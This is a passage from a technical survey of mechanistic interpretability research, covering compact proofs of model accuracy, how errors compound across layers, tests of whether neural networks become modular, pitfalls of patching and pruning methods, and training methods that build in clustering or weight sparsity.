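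The calculation also counts the whole account as wrong if any description is wrong, which is too strict when the other parts can compensate. It is too lenient in assuming that the list of parts is complete. Barez and colleagues note that researchers who find a mechanism often cannot tell whether it is enough to produce a behaviour or is one of several that produce it together. Most methods for finding circuits also explain only how a model chose a single token. Even with a correct explanation for each word of a threatening email, a researcher might not be able to explain why the model wrote a threat.

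Interactions are a separate source of error. Among 100 modules there are

100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950

pairs that might affect each other. This counts each pair once, assumes that any module can affect any other, and ignores effects that need three or more modules together. (There are 161,700 possible groups of three.) Good interfaces can reduce the number a great deal. If the modules form ten groups of ten, and each group affects the others only as a unit, there are 450 pairs inside the groups and 45 pairs of groups, for a total of 495. This is the saving that near-decomposability offers, but researchers can only count on it if they have shown that the other interactions are negligible.

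### Turning explanations into proofs

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) measures what an explanation of the parts implies about the whole by using the explanation to prove that a model's accuracy is at least some figure. Running the model on every possible input always proves the exact accuracy and requires no understanding. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof, and an accurate one should also keep the guaranteed figure close to the true one.

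Researchers trained 151 very small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. Each model had one attention head and no MLP. The researchers explained the models' behavior in two steps. The head pays more attention to larger numbers, about 3.4 times more for each increase of one, and then copies the numbers it attends to. The path that bypasses the head contributes almost nothing to the output.

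The explanation isn't exact, so any proof that uses it has to account for what it leaves out. The researchers set whatever they could not explain to the values that would do the most damage, rather than simply ablating it, and the guarantee still holds.

| Method of proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of calculations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
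| Split the model into its three paths and check far fewer cases | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Use more of the explanation to check fewer cases still | 70.2% | 2 million |
| Also replace one matrix with a simpler one, and put only a crude limit on the error | 0.0003% | 2 million |

The last guarantee is worthless, since random guessing would be right about 1.6% of the time. But the models are the same in every row, and they are almost always right.

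Gross and colleagues traced one such failure to the way errors combine. The product of several matrices determines how much attention the model pays to each number, and this product is very close to a much simpler matrix. But when the researchers simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the errors combined in the worst possible way, their upper limit on the total error was orders of magnitude larger than the real error. To show that the errors combine less badly than that, they had to multiply out the full matrices, which is the work they wanted to avoid. They suspect that many networks have no short, human-readable reason why small errors stay small.

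A weak guarantee therefore means that what people know about the parts doesn't imply much about the whole, at least by that method of proof. It isn't evidence that the model works badly. Ruling out the worst combination of errors is a stricter standard than anyone needs for predicting what usually happens, but it is the right one for ruling out a dangerous behaviour.

### Explaining how the parts combine

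Later work suggests that explanations often lack an account of how the parts work together. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) studied small networks that had learned to combine rearrangements of five objects. Two earlier teams had correctly described properties of the individual neurons but proposed different algorithms for the network. When Wu and colleagues tried to turn one of these accounts into a proof, the guaranteed accuracy was 0% for every network. They then worked out how the neurons combine. For 45 of 100 networks, the new explanation guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95%, and checking it took about a third as long as trying every input.

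The new guarantee was still 0% for roughly half of the networks. Inspection showed that many of these deviated from the explanation, so the failed proofs had exposed real gaps. But the researchers warn that a useless guarantee is only weak evidence against an explanation, because the proof may have set the guarantee lower than necessary. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, use the disagreement between the two earlier teams to argue that the field needs criteria for choosing between explanations. They consider compact proofs a promising approach, though Jaburi also worked on the proofs for these networks.

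The network that learned clock arithmetic provides another example. Researchers had described what goes into and comes out of its MLP, but not how the neurons turn one into the other. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained this step for a variant of the network in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). They found that each neuron in effect calculates the area of one thin rectangle under a curve, and that adding the rectangles approximates the total area. Mathematicians have long known how to bound the error of such an approximation, so the researchers could prove a meaningful bound without trying every input. They didn't need to assume the worst about how the neurons' errors combine, because they knew what the neurons were computing together.

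These proofs required people to study each network by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) outlines how to construct them automatically from a crosscoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and a crosscoder does this for several layers at once. If ε is the largest possible error after a given layer, then

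ε(this layer) ≤ K × ε(previous layer) + new error,

where K is the most by which the layer can magnify a difference in its input. For example, if every layer adds an error of 0.01 and K is 2, the limit after ten layers is about 10. If K is 1, it is only 0.1. In the small story-writing model that the researchers studied, the method gave meaningful limits within a single MLP layer but not for the whole model.

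Part of the new error at each layer comes from features that interact at the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for 30% of the total strength of the features at a neuron. The researchers raised this to 80% by penalising interactions when they trained the crosscoder. With a milder penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved about 60% of the performance that the full description recovered, compared with 10% for an ordinary crosscoder. The model itself did not change, so how much its parts seem to interact depends partly on how people divide it up. But the description that reached 80% recovered only half as much of the performance of the layer they tested.

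### Two ways to keep errors under control

Gross and colleagues suggested replacing worst-case guarantees with estimates of what typically happens. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, did this for networks made only of MLP layers. They approximated the distribution of activations at each layer and used it to calculate the distribution at the next. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, this estimated the average output more efficiently than running random inputs through the network, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. So errors don't have to grow out of control if one keeps track of their statistics. However, the networks were untrained, with random weights, and the method works less well as networks get deeper. It also predicts a network's average output without identifying any parts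 that do particular jobs, so it is more an alternative to understanding the modules than a way of combining what people know about them.

The other approach is to give the layers explicit interfaces. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, want to prove that a sparse autoencoder stays close to the model it describes even when someone replaces words in the input with synonyms. Existing tools cannot check a whole language model at once, so Ladner and Althoff propose checking it block by block. For each block, a verifier would assume the inputs lie within a certain range and calculate a range that must contain all the outputs. If each block's output range falls within the range assumed for the next block, the results combine into a proof about the entire model.

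Ladner and Althoff have not yet achieved this even for a model as small as GPT-2. The calculated ranges tend to be much wider than the real ones, and the errors accumulate over the layers. At layer 6, the range they could handle was about five times too small. They could spend more computing time on tighter calculations, or assume a wider range for the next block, although a wider range may cause problems further along. They also suggest that the developer could retrain some blocks so that small changes in their inputs have less effect, which would mean changing the model to make it easier to verify.

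## Do networks become modular when nobody asks them to?

Designers don't divide an ordinary network into parts with separate jobs, but training might. Researchers first looked for such parts in the weights, and later in patterns of activity across many neurons.

### Grouping neurons by their connections

Daniel Filan, who proposed inspecting models before release, also led an early search for structural modularity. Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, treated a network as a graph in which each neuron is a point and each weight is a link. The larger the weight, whether positive or negative, the stronger the link. An algorithm then divided the neurons into 12 clusters, trying to keep strong links inside clusters. A score called the normalised cut, or n-cut, measures how well it succeeded:

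n-cut = W₁/V₁ + W₂/V₂ + … + W₁₂/V₁₂

For each cluster, W is the total strength of the links that leave it, and V is the total strength of the links attached to its neurons (a link between two neurons in the cluster counts twice). Dividing the n-cut by 12 gives the average share of a cluster's link strength that leads outside it, so a lower score means the clusters are more separate.

A few very large weights can make any network look clustered. Filan and colleagues therefore compared each network with copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. For small networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, the n-cut, which is lower when a network is more clustered, averaged 10.02, against 10.17 for the shuffled copies. The gap grew to 8.35 against 9.25 when they trained the networks with dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, and pruned them by setting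 90% of their weights to zero. They pruned because pressure to economise on connections may make biological networks modular. They also tested six large image classifiers that other researchers had trained, and each had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of its 100 shuffled copies.

These differences are reliable but small. VGG-16, a large classifier, scored 7.80 against 8.21 for its shuffled copies, so about 65% of a typical cluster's connection strength was to neurons outside the cluster, compared with 68% in the copies. VGG-16 is therefore not nearly decomposable in Simon's sense, which requires parts to interact more strongly within themselves than with each other.

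The results also varied with the type of network and training. Small convolutional networks, which are designed to process images, were usually no more clustered than their shuffled copies. Penalising large weights during training sometimes left a network much less clustered than its copies.

Still, the clustering seems to come from learning. Networks that memorised 3,000 random labels for random images became more clustered than untrained networks, while those that failed to learn such labels did not. The task also mattered. Relative to their shuffled copies, networks that added two different digits shown side by side were more clustered than networks that saw two examples of the same digit and only had to name it. This fits the idea that separate groups of neurons process the two digits, but it doesn't show that they do.

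A 2020 paper on the same measure was titled *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular*. In 2021, Filan and colleagues wrote only that clustering gives hope that networks are "in some sense modular".

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether the clusters had separate jobs. They ablated each cluster's neurons in a given layer and compared the damage with that from ablating random groups of the same size in the same layer. More clusters than expected were unusually important to the network's accuracy, but in several networks the typical cluster was no more important than a random group. A single image could often excite a whole cluster strongly, which suggests that the neurons in a cluster detect related things. However, ablating a cluster rarely harmed some classes of image much more than others, and the difference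 was usually smaller than when they ablated a random group. So some clusters seem to specialise, but the method can't identify their jobs, and they don't correspond to the classes the network was trained to recognise.

### Finding the weights that a task needs

Two computations can pass through the same neurons and still use different weights, so Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, looked for modules among the weights. They trained a network, froze its weights, and then trained a mask to keep as few weights as possible while preserving performance on one task. The mask could only keep or remove each weight, not rescale it, since rescaling might change what the network computed. The remaining weights were the ones the task needed, and the researchers could then remove those weights and see what else stopped working.

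They applied this to one network that could either add or multiply two numbers, and to another that added two separate pairs of numbers. (All the arithmetic kept only the last two digits, so guessing would be right 1% of the time.)

| Network's two tasks | Weights removed | Accuracy on first task | Accuracy on second task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition and multiplication | Those needed for addition | 13% | 69% |
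| Addition and multiplication | Those needed for multiplication | 20% | 17% |
| Adding pair 1 and adding pair 2 | Those needed for pair 1 | 20% | 94% |
| Adding pair 1 and adding pair 2 | Those needed for pair 2 | 92% | 21% |

Addition and multiplication don't doubly dissociate. Removing the weights for addition leaves much of the multiplication working, but removing the weights for multiplication, which needs 3.8 times as many, destroys both. The network's additions of two separate pairs of numbers do doubly dissociate, although they are the same operation. Where a programmer would have written one function for adding and called it twice, the network learned addition twice, in two different sets of weights, apparently because the pairs arrived through different inputs.

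The network has separable parts, but they are awkward for anyone trying to understand it, because someone who had worked out how it adds the first pair would have to start again on the second. Csordás and colleagues suggest that networks rarely reuse a part because this would require sending different data to the same place in the same format, which is hard to learn through ordinary training. They found similar duplication in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Some combinations of commands depended on their own weights, even though they followed the same rules as the rest.

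In image classifiers, they found weights that mattered almost entirely to one class. Removing those for "airplane" made the network mistake airplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against a blue background. Hod and colleagues found little sign of this specialisation when they removed clusters of neurons, so whether a network appears modular depends partly on whether researchers remove neurons or weights.

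A mask could also create an ability instead of revealing one, since other researchers had shown that an untrained network can perform a task if the right weights are kept. Csordás and colleagues checked for this by masking only half of a network's layers. If the masked half had begun to compute something new, it should no longer have worked with the other half. Performance fell only a little in nearly every case. The exception was a large network for the two additions, which may have had several ways to compute the same answer. When the team removed the weights for one addition from only the middle layers, the network still got both sums right about 90% of the time, which also suggests that it had more than one way to compute them.

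### Separate computations in the same neurons

Clusters and masks both describe a network in terms of its neurons and weights, so they can miss separate computations that are spread across the same neurons.

Suppose a network uses two signals, a = 3 and b = 1, and stores them in two neurons after a 45-degree rotation:

- first neuron = (a − b)/√2 ≈ 1.41
- second neuron = (a + b)/√2 ≈ 2.83

Later layers can recover the signals by rotating back, using a = (first + second)/√2 and b = (second − first)/√2. If an experimenter sets the first neuron to zero, both formulas give 2.83/√2 = 2. Both signals are now wrong, and the experimenter might conclude that the network can't process a without doing the same to b.

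The experimenter could instead delete the direction that carries a, which weights both neurons equally. This means subtracting 3/√2 ≈ 2.12 from both activations, leaving −0.71 and 0.71. The recovered signals are then a = 0 and b = 1, so the experimenter has removed a without changing b, even though neither signal had its own neuron.

A rotation isn't always enough, because it keeps perpendicular directions perpendicular. Suppose the first neuron stores a + b and the second stores b. If a is 3 and b is 1, the activations are 4 and 1. Changing a affects only the first neuron, while changing b affects both equally, so the two directions are 45 degrees apart. No rotation can align both with separate axes, but subtracting the second activation from the first separates the signals. Deleting b then leaves activations of 3 and 0, so a is intact.

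Saha and colleagues used this idea to define three levels of modularity. A network is modular at the level of neurons if each computation has its own set of neurons. It has orthogonal modularity if some rotation separates the computations into different subspaces, meaning sets of directions in the space of possible activations. It has linear modularity if a reversible linear map, which can also stretch and skew the space, separates them. A network that is modular at one level is also modular at the levels after it. They limited how much more the linear map could stretch some directions than others, because extreme stretching could magnify differences that hardly matter to the network.

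### How they trained and scored the split

Saha and colleagues looked for the splits in two ways. For small networks with known tasks, they trained the map so that a simple readout from subspace A could solve task A and one from subspace B could solve task B. Everything else went into a third, residual subspace. Image and language models have no such pair of tasks, so they trained the map on examples that shared one property but differed in another. A photograph and a painting of the same scene should be close together in the content subspace, and two different scenes painted in the same style should be close in the style subspace.

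For the small networks, they then deleted each subspace at every step of the computation and measured accuracy on new trials. Their double dissociation index is

DDI = (smaller of the two intended drops in accuracy) − (larger of the two unintended drops),

or zero if this is negative. An intended drop is the harm that deleting a subspace does to its own task, and an unintended drop is the harm it does to the other one.

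One set of networks received moving, coloured signals and had to report either the motion or the colour. Accuracy was about 87% on each task. Deleting the motion subspace reduced accuracy by 36 percentage points on motion and 4 on colour. Deleting the colour subspace reduced accuracy by 31 points on colour and 3 on motion. The index is therefore about 0.31 − 0.04 = 0.27, or 0.28 before rounding the drops. The index can reach 1 in principle, but perfect separation would score only about 0.37 here. Each question had two possible answers, so deleting a subspace would reduce accuracy on its own task from 87% to the 50% expected from guessing, and leave the other task unaffected.

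These were recurrent networks, which process an input step by step and feed their own activity back in each time. Other recurrent networks in the study learned 11 tasks at once. The main comparison was between two tasks with nothing in common: pointing in the direction opposite a signal, and choosing the stronger of two signals. Some networks used softplus neurons, whose output is never negative, and others used tanh neurons, whose output lies between −1 and 1.

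| Recurrent network | Single neurons | After a rotation | After a linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus, two unrelated tasks | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Tanh, two unrelated tasks | 0.00 | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Tanh, motion and colour | about 0 | about 0 | about 0.28 |

In the tanh network with unrelated tasks, a more thorough search for the best set of neurons raised the index only from 0.00 to 0.08. Earlier researchers had concluded that such networks were not modular, which by this measure is true of the neurons but not of the network as a whole. The softplus network is clearly modular even in its neurons. It scores slightly lower for the linear map than for the rotation. Since every rotation is also a linear map, this shows that the search doesn't always find the best split.

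The result depends on the tasks having little in common. When one task was the other plus a delay, or used the same comparison with an extra instruction about which signals to ignore, the highest index was 0.05 in softplus networks and 0.002 in tanh networks. Networks seem to share parts between these tasks, which is efficient. But most things people want to understand about a language model, such as how it writes a persuasive email and how it writes a deceptive one, probably overlap far more than pointing away from a signal and comparing two signals. The motion and colour networks also had a substantial shared part, since deleting their residual subspace reduced accuracy on both tasks by about 15 points.

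### Finding information is not the same as finding its use

According to the abstract, content and style in image models, and grammar and meaning in language models, can be separated "under subspace ablation". But the experiments on these models tested retrieval, by finding the nearest neighbours of an image or sentence in each subspace. They didn't ablate anything and then test behaviour.

The retrieval results were strong. In Swin-Base, an image model, neighbours in the style subspace shared an image's style 16 times as often as neighbours in the content subspace did. The ratio was 7 with a rotation and 1.1 when the subspaces had to consist of whole neurons. In the language model GPT-2 XL, the meaning subspace picked out the sentence with matching grammar only about 5% as often as the grammar subspace did. The exception was ResNets, a widely used family of image models, where the style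 ratio was at most about 1.25.

These results show that the information is present and separable, but the model might not use it in that form. In the motion and colour networks, for example, a standard method found one direction that predicted the strength of the motion signal and another that predicted the strength of the colour signal, each accounting for more than three quarters of the variation. Yet deleting either direction changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Testing prediction alone would have wrongly suggested that the network used these directions to make its decisions. So far, the evidence that separate subspaces do separate jobs comes only from recurrent networks with 256 neurons. Saha and colleagues call behavioural tests on image and language models "a natural next step".

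### Can a search find separation that the model doesn't use?

A sufficiently flexible map might separate almost anything, so the researchers tried to make their method fail. In the motion and colour networks, maps trained on the real answers had an average index of 0.26, compared with 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers and 0.0009 for random maps with the same amount of stretching. Shuffling the labels for content and style also removed nearly all the separation in Swin-Base. Finally, the method could not find separate subspaces for an image's exact content and its category, which is the correct result because the exact content determines the category.

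This is good evidence that the maps respond to something real in the activations, but it doesn't rule out a subtler mistake that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) had described. That paper studied patching, in which an experimenter copies part of a network's activity on one input into its run on another and checks whether the output changes to match.

Suppose a network has two directions of activity. The first is +1 for one input and −1 for another, but has no effect on later parts of the network. The second could change the output but is always 0. The two inputs produce the states (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Copying the whole first state into the second run doesn't change the output, because the second number stays at 0. But copying only the component along the diagonal, halfway between the two directions, turns (−1, 0) into (0, 1). The second number is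 now 1, so the output changes. The copying has switched on a pathway the network never uses, which the experimenter could mistake for the place where the network stores the difference between the inputs.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in the task where a language model must choose between "John" and "Mary". Their search found a direction in one MLP layer that seemed to carry the position of the names, although earlier work had found that this layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They also found a direction in the residual stream that further experiments confirmed the model does use, so patching can work. Even if the whole state has no effect, the model may still use its parts, since two pathways might cancel each other out. Makelov and colleagues considered this unlikely, because the cancellation would have to happen in a great many layers.

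Deleting a direction can cause the same mistake. Removing the diagonal from the state (1, 0) leaves (0.5, −0.5), which also disturbs the unused pathway. If the unread signal were active only during task A, the deletion would harm task A and spare task B. A double dissociation therefore shows that deleting each subspace breaks one task, but not that the network normally performs that task there. Shuffled labels don't test for this, because the unread signal does vary with the task.

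The latest evidence suggests that the danger depends heavily on what the search rewards. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) examined a popular method that learns which part of a model's state to copy. Copying the learned part often changes the output more than copying the whole state, even though the whole includes the part. They proved that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If copying the whole state has an effect of 1 and copying the learned part has an effect of 3, the rest must have an effect of about −2. In a small model judging film reviews, copying the learned direction just before the output had three times the effect of copying the whole state there.

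Most of this excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, to target the effect of the whole state. The usual objective keeps rewarding larger effects, so the search tends to select parts whose effects the rest of the state normally cancels. With that objective, the method also found effects at places inside the network where copying the whole state had no significant effect. A search that rewards large effects can therefore find apparent structure where there is no evidence that the model uses any.

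Saha and colleagues' objectives are less exposed to this problem because they reward subspaces for containing the right information, not for the damage done by deleting them. However, in the recurrent networks that learned 11 tasks, they scored each split every 100 rounds of training with a stand-in for the double dissociation index and kept the best one. This selects for apparent separation, though much less directly than training for it would. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) proposes a different safeguard, looking for subspaces that are as independent of each other as possible. This would reject the misleading diagonal above, because in both states the amount along the diagonal exactly matches the amount along the perpendicular direction, so either can be inferred from the other.

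None of these methods produces a list of a network's modules. Clustering can divide up a network without anyone knowing what the network does, but it doesn't show what each cluster does. Masks and the searches by Saha and colleagues can link parts to functions, but only functions the experimenter thought to test. This is a serious limitation for anyone looking for a dangerous ability nobody suspected.

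## Does building in modularity or sparsity make a network easier to understand?

Ordinary training leaves networks only slightly clustered, but developers can change the training. Some researchers have rewarded networks for keeping their connections inside separate clusters. Others have penalised long connections or allowed only a small number of connections. The resulting networks differ from ordinary ones, so anyone who uses them has to weigh the gain in understanding against the drawbacks of the constraint.

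### Training for separate clusters

Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Training of Neural Networks aids Interpretability*, divide the neurons on each side of a layer of weights into clusters, and match each cluster of inputs with a cluster of outputs. They define clusterability as the share of the layer's squared weight that lies inside the clusters:

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) ÷ (sum of all squared weights)

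For example, suppose a layer connects four input neurons to four output neurons. Inputs 1 and 2 form one cluster with outputs 1 and 2, and inputs 3 and 4 form another with outputs 3 and 4. Every weight inside a cluster is 2, and every weight between clusters is 1.

| | Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Input 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Output 1** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Output 2** | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| **Output 3** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
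| **Output 4** | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The eight weights inside clusters contribute 8 × 2² = 32, and the eight between clusters contribute 8 × 1² = 8. The clusterability is therefore 32 ÷ 40 = 0.8. Without squaring it would be 16 ÷ 24, or about 0.67. Squaring makes large weights count for more, so a few strong connections between clusters lower the score more than many weak ones.

If a layer's weights have no pattern, dividing it into k equal clusters gives a clusterability score of about 1/k, the share of weights that fall inside clusters by chance. Golechha and colleagues searched for two clusters in an ordinary network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The best clustering they found scored about 0.6, compared with 0.5 expected by chance. Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model, also scored 0.60 with two clusters. With four, it scored 0.24, slightly below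 the 0.25 expected by chance, which is possible because the search doesn't maximise clusterability directly.

To increase the score, Golechha and colleagues changed the quantity that training minimises to

loss = prediction error − λ × C,

where λ sets how much clusterability matters compared with accuracy. They decided in advance which neurons would belong to which cluster, simply by splitting each layer into equal blocks. Starting from clusters that already fitted the weights slightly better made no difference by the end. The designers therefore chose the boundaries of the modules, but left it to training to decide what each module would do.

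The method separates small networks into clusters very well. Two more rounds of training raised Pythia-70m's score to 0.98 with two clusters and 0.97 with four. A small transformer learned clock arithmetic perfectly with every component completely clustered.

Clustering also made circuits smaller. For each class of photograph, the researchers removed connections that didn't help the network recognise it and counted the remaining parameters. The circuits in the ordinary network had 61.25% more parameters on average, so those in the clustered network were about 38% smaller. That leaves less to study, but some of the reduction may follow directly from the training. The new loss pushes the weights between clusters towards zero, so removing them barely affects recognition, even if the computation inside the clusters is as complicated as before.

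### Separate clusters without separate jobs

The evidence that the clusters specialise is weaker, and the paper's claims about it changed between versions. An earlier version reported that clusters in the CIFAR-10 network specialised in certain classes. One cluster could recognise trucks by itself, and the network could not recognise them without it. The same was true of another cluster for deer. But an ordinary network divided into blocks might also show some specialisation. In a later version, Golechha and colleagues concluded that clustered models form smaller circuits but do not specialise more than ordinary ones.

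Their experiment on the language model GPT-2 shows how easy it is to misread this kind of result. They divided its MLP layers into four clusters and tested each cluster with the other three switched off. According to the appendix of the earlier version, the reported numbers count the clusters that failed when working alone, so a count of one means that each of the other three could produce the right answer by itself. In the main text of that version, however, they treat the numbers as counts of the clusters needed, and conclude that the clustered model needed only one or two for most predictions while the ordinary model often needed three or four.

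On that reading, the clusters in the modular model were often interchangeable. If they had divided the work between them, usually one cluster would have succeeded and the other three would have failed. The clusters may also have hardly mattered for these predictions, because the attention layers were still running and might have been mainly responsible for them. Neither explanation involves a division of labour between the clusters. In Béna and Goodman's experiment too, separating the modules was not enough to make them specialise.

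Clustering doesn't seem to have changed the algorithm the transformer learned for clock arithmetic either. The clustered version represented numbers with the same kind of Fourier pattern that researchers had found in the ordinary one.

Golechha and colleagues argue that clustering should still make such a network easier to study, because it leaves less room for superposition. Superposition relies on nearly perpendicular directions, and the number of these grows exponentially with the number of neurons. If it doubled with every four neurons, a layer of 64 neurons would have room for 2¹⁶ = 65,536 directions, but four separate clusters of 16 would have room for only 4 × 2⁴ = 64 in total. This would make a search for features much shorter, but it would also limit what the network can represent. The researchers left it to future work to train sparse autoencoders on clustered models and test whether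 the features are easier to identify.

### Making long connections expensive

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, let training decide where the modules should be. They took the idea from brains, where long connections between neurons use energy and space. The neurons in an ordinary network have no location, and anyone can swap two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, without changing what the network does. Brain-inspired modular training gives each neuron a position and adds a cost for wiring:

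loss = prediction error + λ × (sum over connections of length × size of weight)

A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 6 carries the same penalty as a weight of 3 over a distance of 1. The method also occasionally swaps neurons within a layer if this shortens the wiring. The swaps bring neurons that work together closer to each other without changing the network's output.

On simple tasks, the wiring came to match the structure of the problem. One network had to calculate two formulas, one using only the first and third inputs and the other only the second and fourth. It split into two parallel modules, one for each formula. Another network had to calculate the distance between two points, which is the square root of a sum. A single active neuron in one of its layers carried the sum. People could see this structure in a drawing of the weights.

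The method lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.5% to 98.0%. On the distance formula, it made the error about eleven times larger, though still small. All the experiments ran on an ordinary computer processor in two hours or less, and Liu and colleagues say it is unclear whether the method works on larger problems.

Liu and colleagues' most surprising result came from a network that learned clock arithmetic with 59 hours on the clock. The network formed three separate modules, and with all three it was always right. Removing one reduced accuracy to 15%, 29% or 34%, depending on which one. They compare this to a majority vote that corrects errors. Since the modules produce each answer together, someone who understood one module perfectly would still have to learn what the others contribute and how the network combines them.

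The modules also depended on chance. When the researchers changed the starting weights by about a millionth, the final wiring changed noticeably, although it usually kept the same tree-like shape with an odd number of modules. Someone who had studied one of these networks would recognise the general plan of the next but would have to work out its details again.

### How much of the benefit comes from sparsity?

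Brain-inspired modular training makes a network sparse by penalizing every nonzero weight, and it makes the remaining connections short. Nainani (2024), in *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared the full method with versions that left out some of its components.

Each network classified handwritten digits. An automatic search then looked for the neurons that mattered most when an image of one digit replaced an image of a similar one. The search compared 8 with 3 and 6 with 5 to find a circuit for closed loops, and pairs such as 4 and 9 to find one for straight lines. The figures below show how far the circuit's output scores were from the whole network's, so lower figures mean a closer match.

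| Training | Closed loops | Straight lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 8.94 | 7.12 |
| Penalty on the size of weights only | 2.34 | 1.38 |
| The same penalty, with swaps | 1.95 | 1.69 |
| Penalty on size and length, without swaps | 1.80 | 1.47 |
| Full method | 1.27 | 1.33 |

The penalty on size ignores where neurons are, yet it produced 86% of the full method's gain on loops and 99% of its gain on straight lines, where the remaining difference is well within the margin of error. The full method reduced the time needed to find a circuit by only about 2% compared with an ordinary network.

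The gap between the ordinary network and the others may also be smaller than it looks. Penalties shrink the weights, which can shrink all of a network's output scores and therefore the differences between them. The neurons that distinguish an 8 from a 3 also may not be detecting loops, since the digits differ in other ways. Comparing the penalised networks with each other is fairer, and suggests that having few connections had a larger effect than having short ones.

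### Allowing only a few connections

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) only limited the number of connections, without requiring modules. They hoped that a neuron with few connections could not easily spread a concept across many other parts of the network.

The researchers trained transformers to predict the next token of Python code. After each update, they kept only the weights with the largest absolute values in each matrix and set the rest to zero. A zeroed weight could return if a later update made it large enough. All the weights could be nonzero at the start, and the number allowed fell over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero at the end. They also limited how many activations could be nonzero at once, to about one in four in most places.

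To measure how easy these models were to understand, the researchers wrote 20 simple tasks. In each one, the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. Examples include deciding whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark, whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, and whether a variable holds a set or a string.

They then searched for the smallest circuit that could do each task. They gave every neuron, and every channel through which a layer reads or writes, a switch that could fix it at its average activation. An optimiser turned off as many of these nodes as it could while keeping the loss on the task at 0.15, equivalent to giving the right token a probability of about 86%. The nonzero weights between the remaining nodes are the edges of the circuit.

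At any given level of performance, the circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. When the researchers switched off only the circuit's nodes, performance on the task became much worse, so the model needed those nodes.

### Following a circuit by hand

The clearest example is the circuit that closes strings. It has 12 nodes and 9 edges, and works in two steps:

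1. An early MLP layer reads the opening quotation mark. One neuron becomes positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that there is a mark. Another becomes positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
2. Later, when the model has to close the string, an attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second signal from it. A positive value makes the model predict a double mark, and a negative value makes it predict a single one.

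Anyone who knows what attention does can follow this explanation from beginning to end. However, 41 edges connect the circuit's four main components to the rest of the network, and this task uses only 9 of those edges. Some of the nodes also respond to other things in ordinary Python code. The explanation is therefore complete for closing strings but doesn't describe everything the circuit's components do.

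The circuit for counting brackets provides a stronger test, because it led the researchers to predict a mistake. One attention head detects opening brackets and averages the signal over all the tokens so far. A later head uses a high average to detect a nested list, which needs two closing brackets. If the signal is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, a flat list with one opening bracket among 10 tokens averages 0.1 and a nested list with two averages 0.2, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But if the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 2 ÷ 40 = 0.05, and the model should misclassify it as flat.

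The whole model did make this mistake on long lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. The researchers could also cause the opposite mistake in the sparse model by putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list. Nobody had selected the circuit for making these predictions, so their success is better evidence that the explanation is right than the circuit's small size is.

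Gao and colleagues chose three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day of one researcher's time to explain. That is far less than the ten person-years in Shah's estimate, but each explanation covered one narrow behaviour instead of a whole network. The work also gets harder quickly. The main channels of the bracket circuit have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. The researchers think this circuit would be difficult to trace at all without the examples from the task.

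### Can pruning find a circuit that isn't there?

A search that turns off thousands of nodes has a great deal of freedom, so the circuit it finds may not match what the model is doing. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained similar models on simple stories and tested for this mismatch. The main result, that sparse models have smaller circuits, mostly held up. It held on two of three tasks, but only for some sparse models on the third, choosing between a full stop and a question mark.

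Drori then ran the search on a nonsense task. The models had learned to follow a clause about a man with "he" and one about a woman with "she". The new task instead required "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's, which would make no sense in a story. The search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was more than 95% accurate. The real task needed only about 10, so circuit size did help distinguish the two tasks. But training wouldn't be expected to produce a circuit for the nonsense task, so the search must have assembled one from parts that do other things.

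The search could also find the wrong circuit for a real task. In sentences like "when Rita was at the store, Leo urged", the next word should be "her", matching the first name. The examples used in the search always named one man and one woman, so a circuit could instead use the second name and output the opposite pronoun. When Drori repeated the search 100 times, 77 of the circuits performed well enough on those examples. Many of those 77 gave almost no probability to the right answer when both names had the same gender. The whole model got about 81% of those same-gender cases right, so it can't have been relying on the shortcut.

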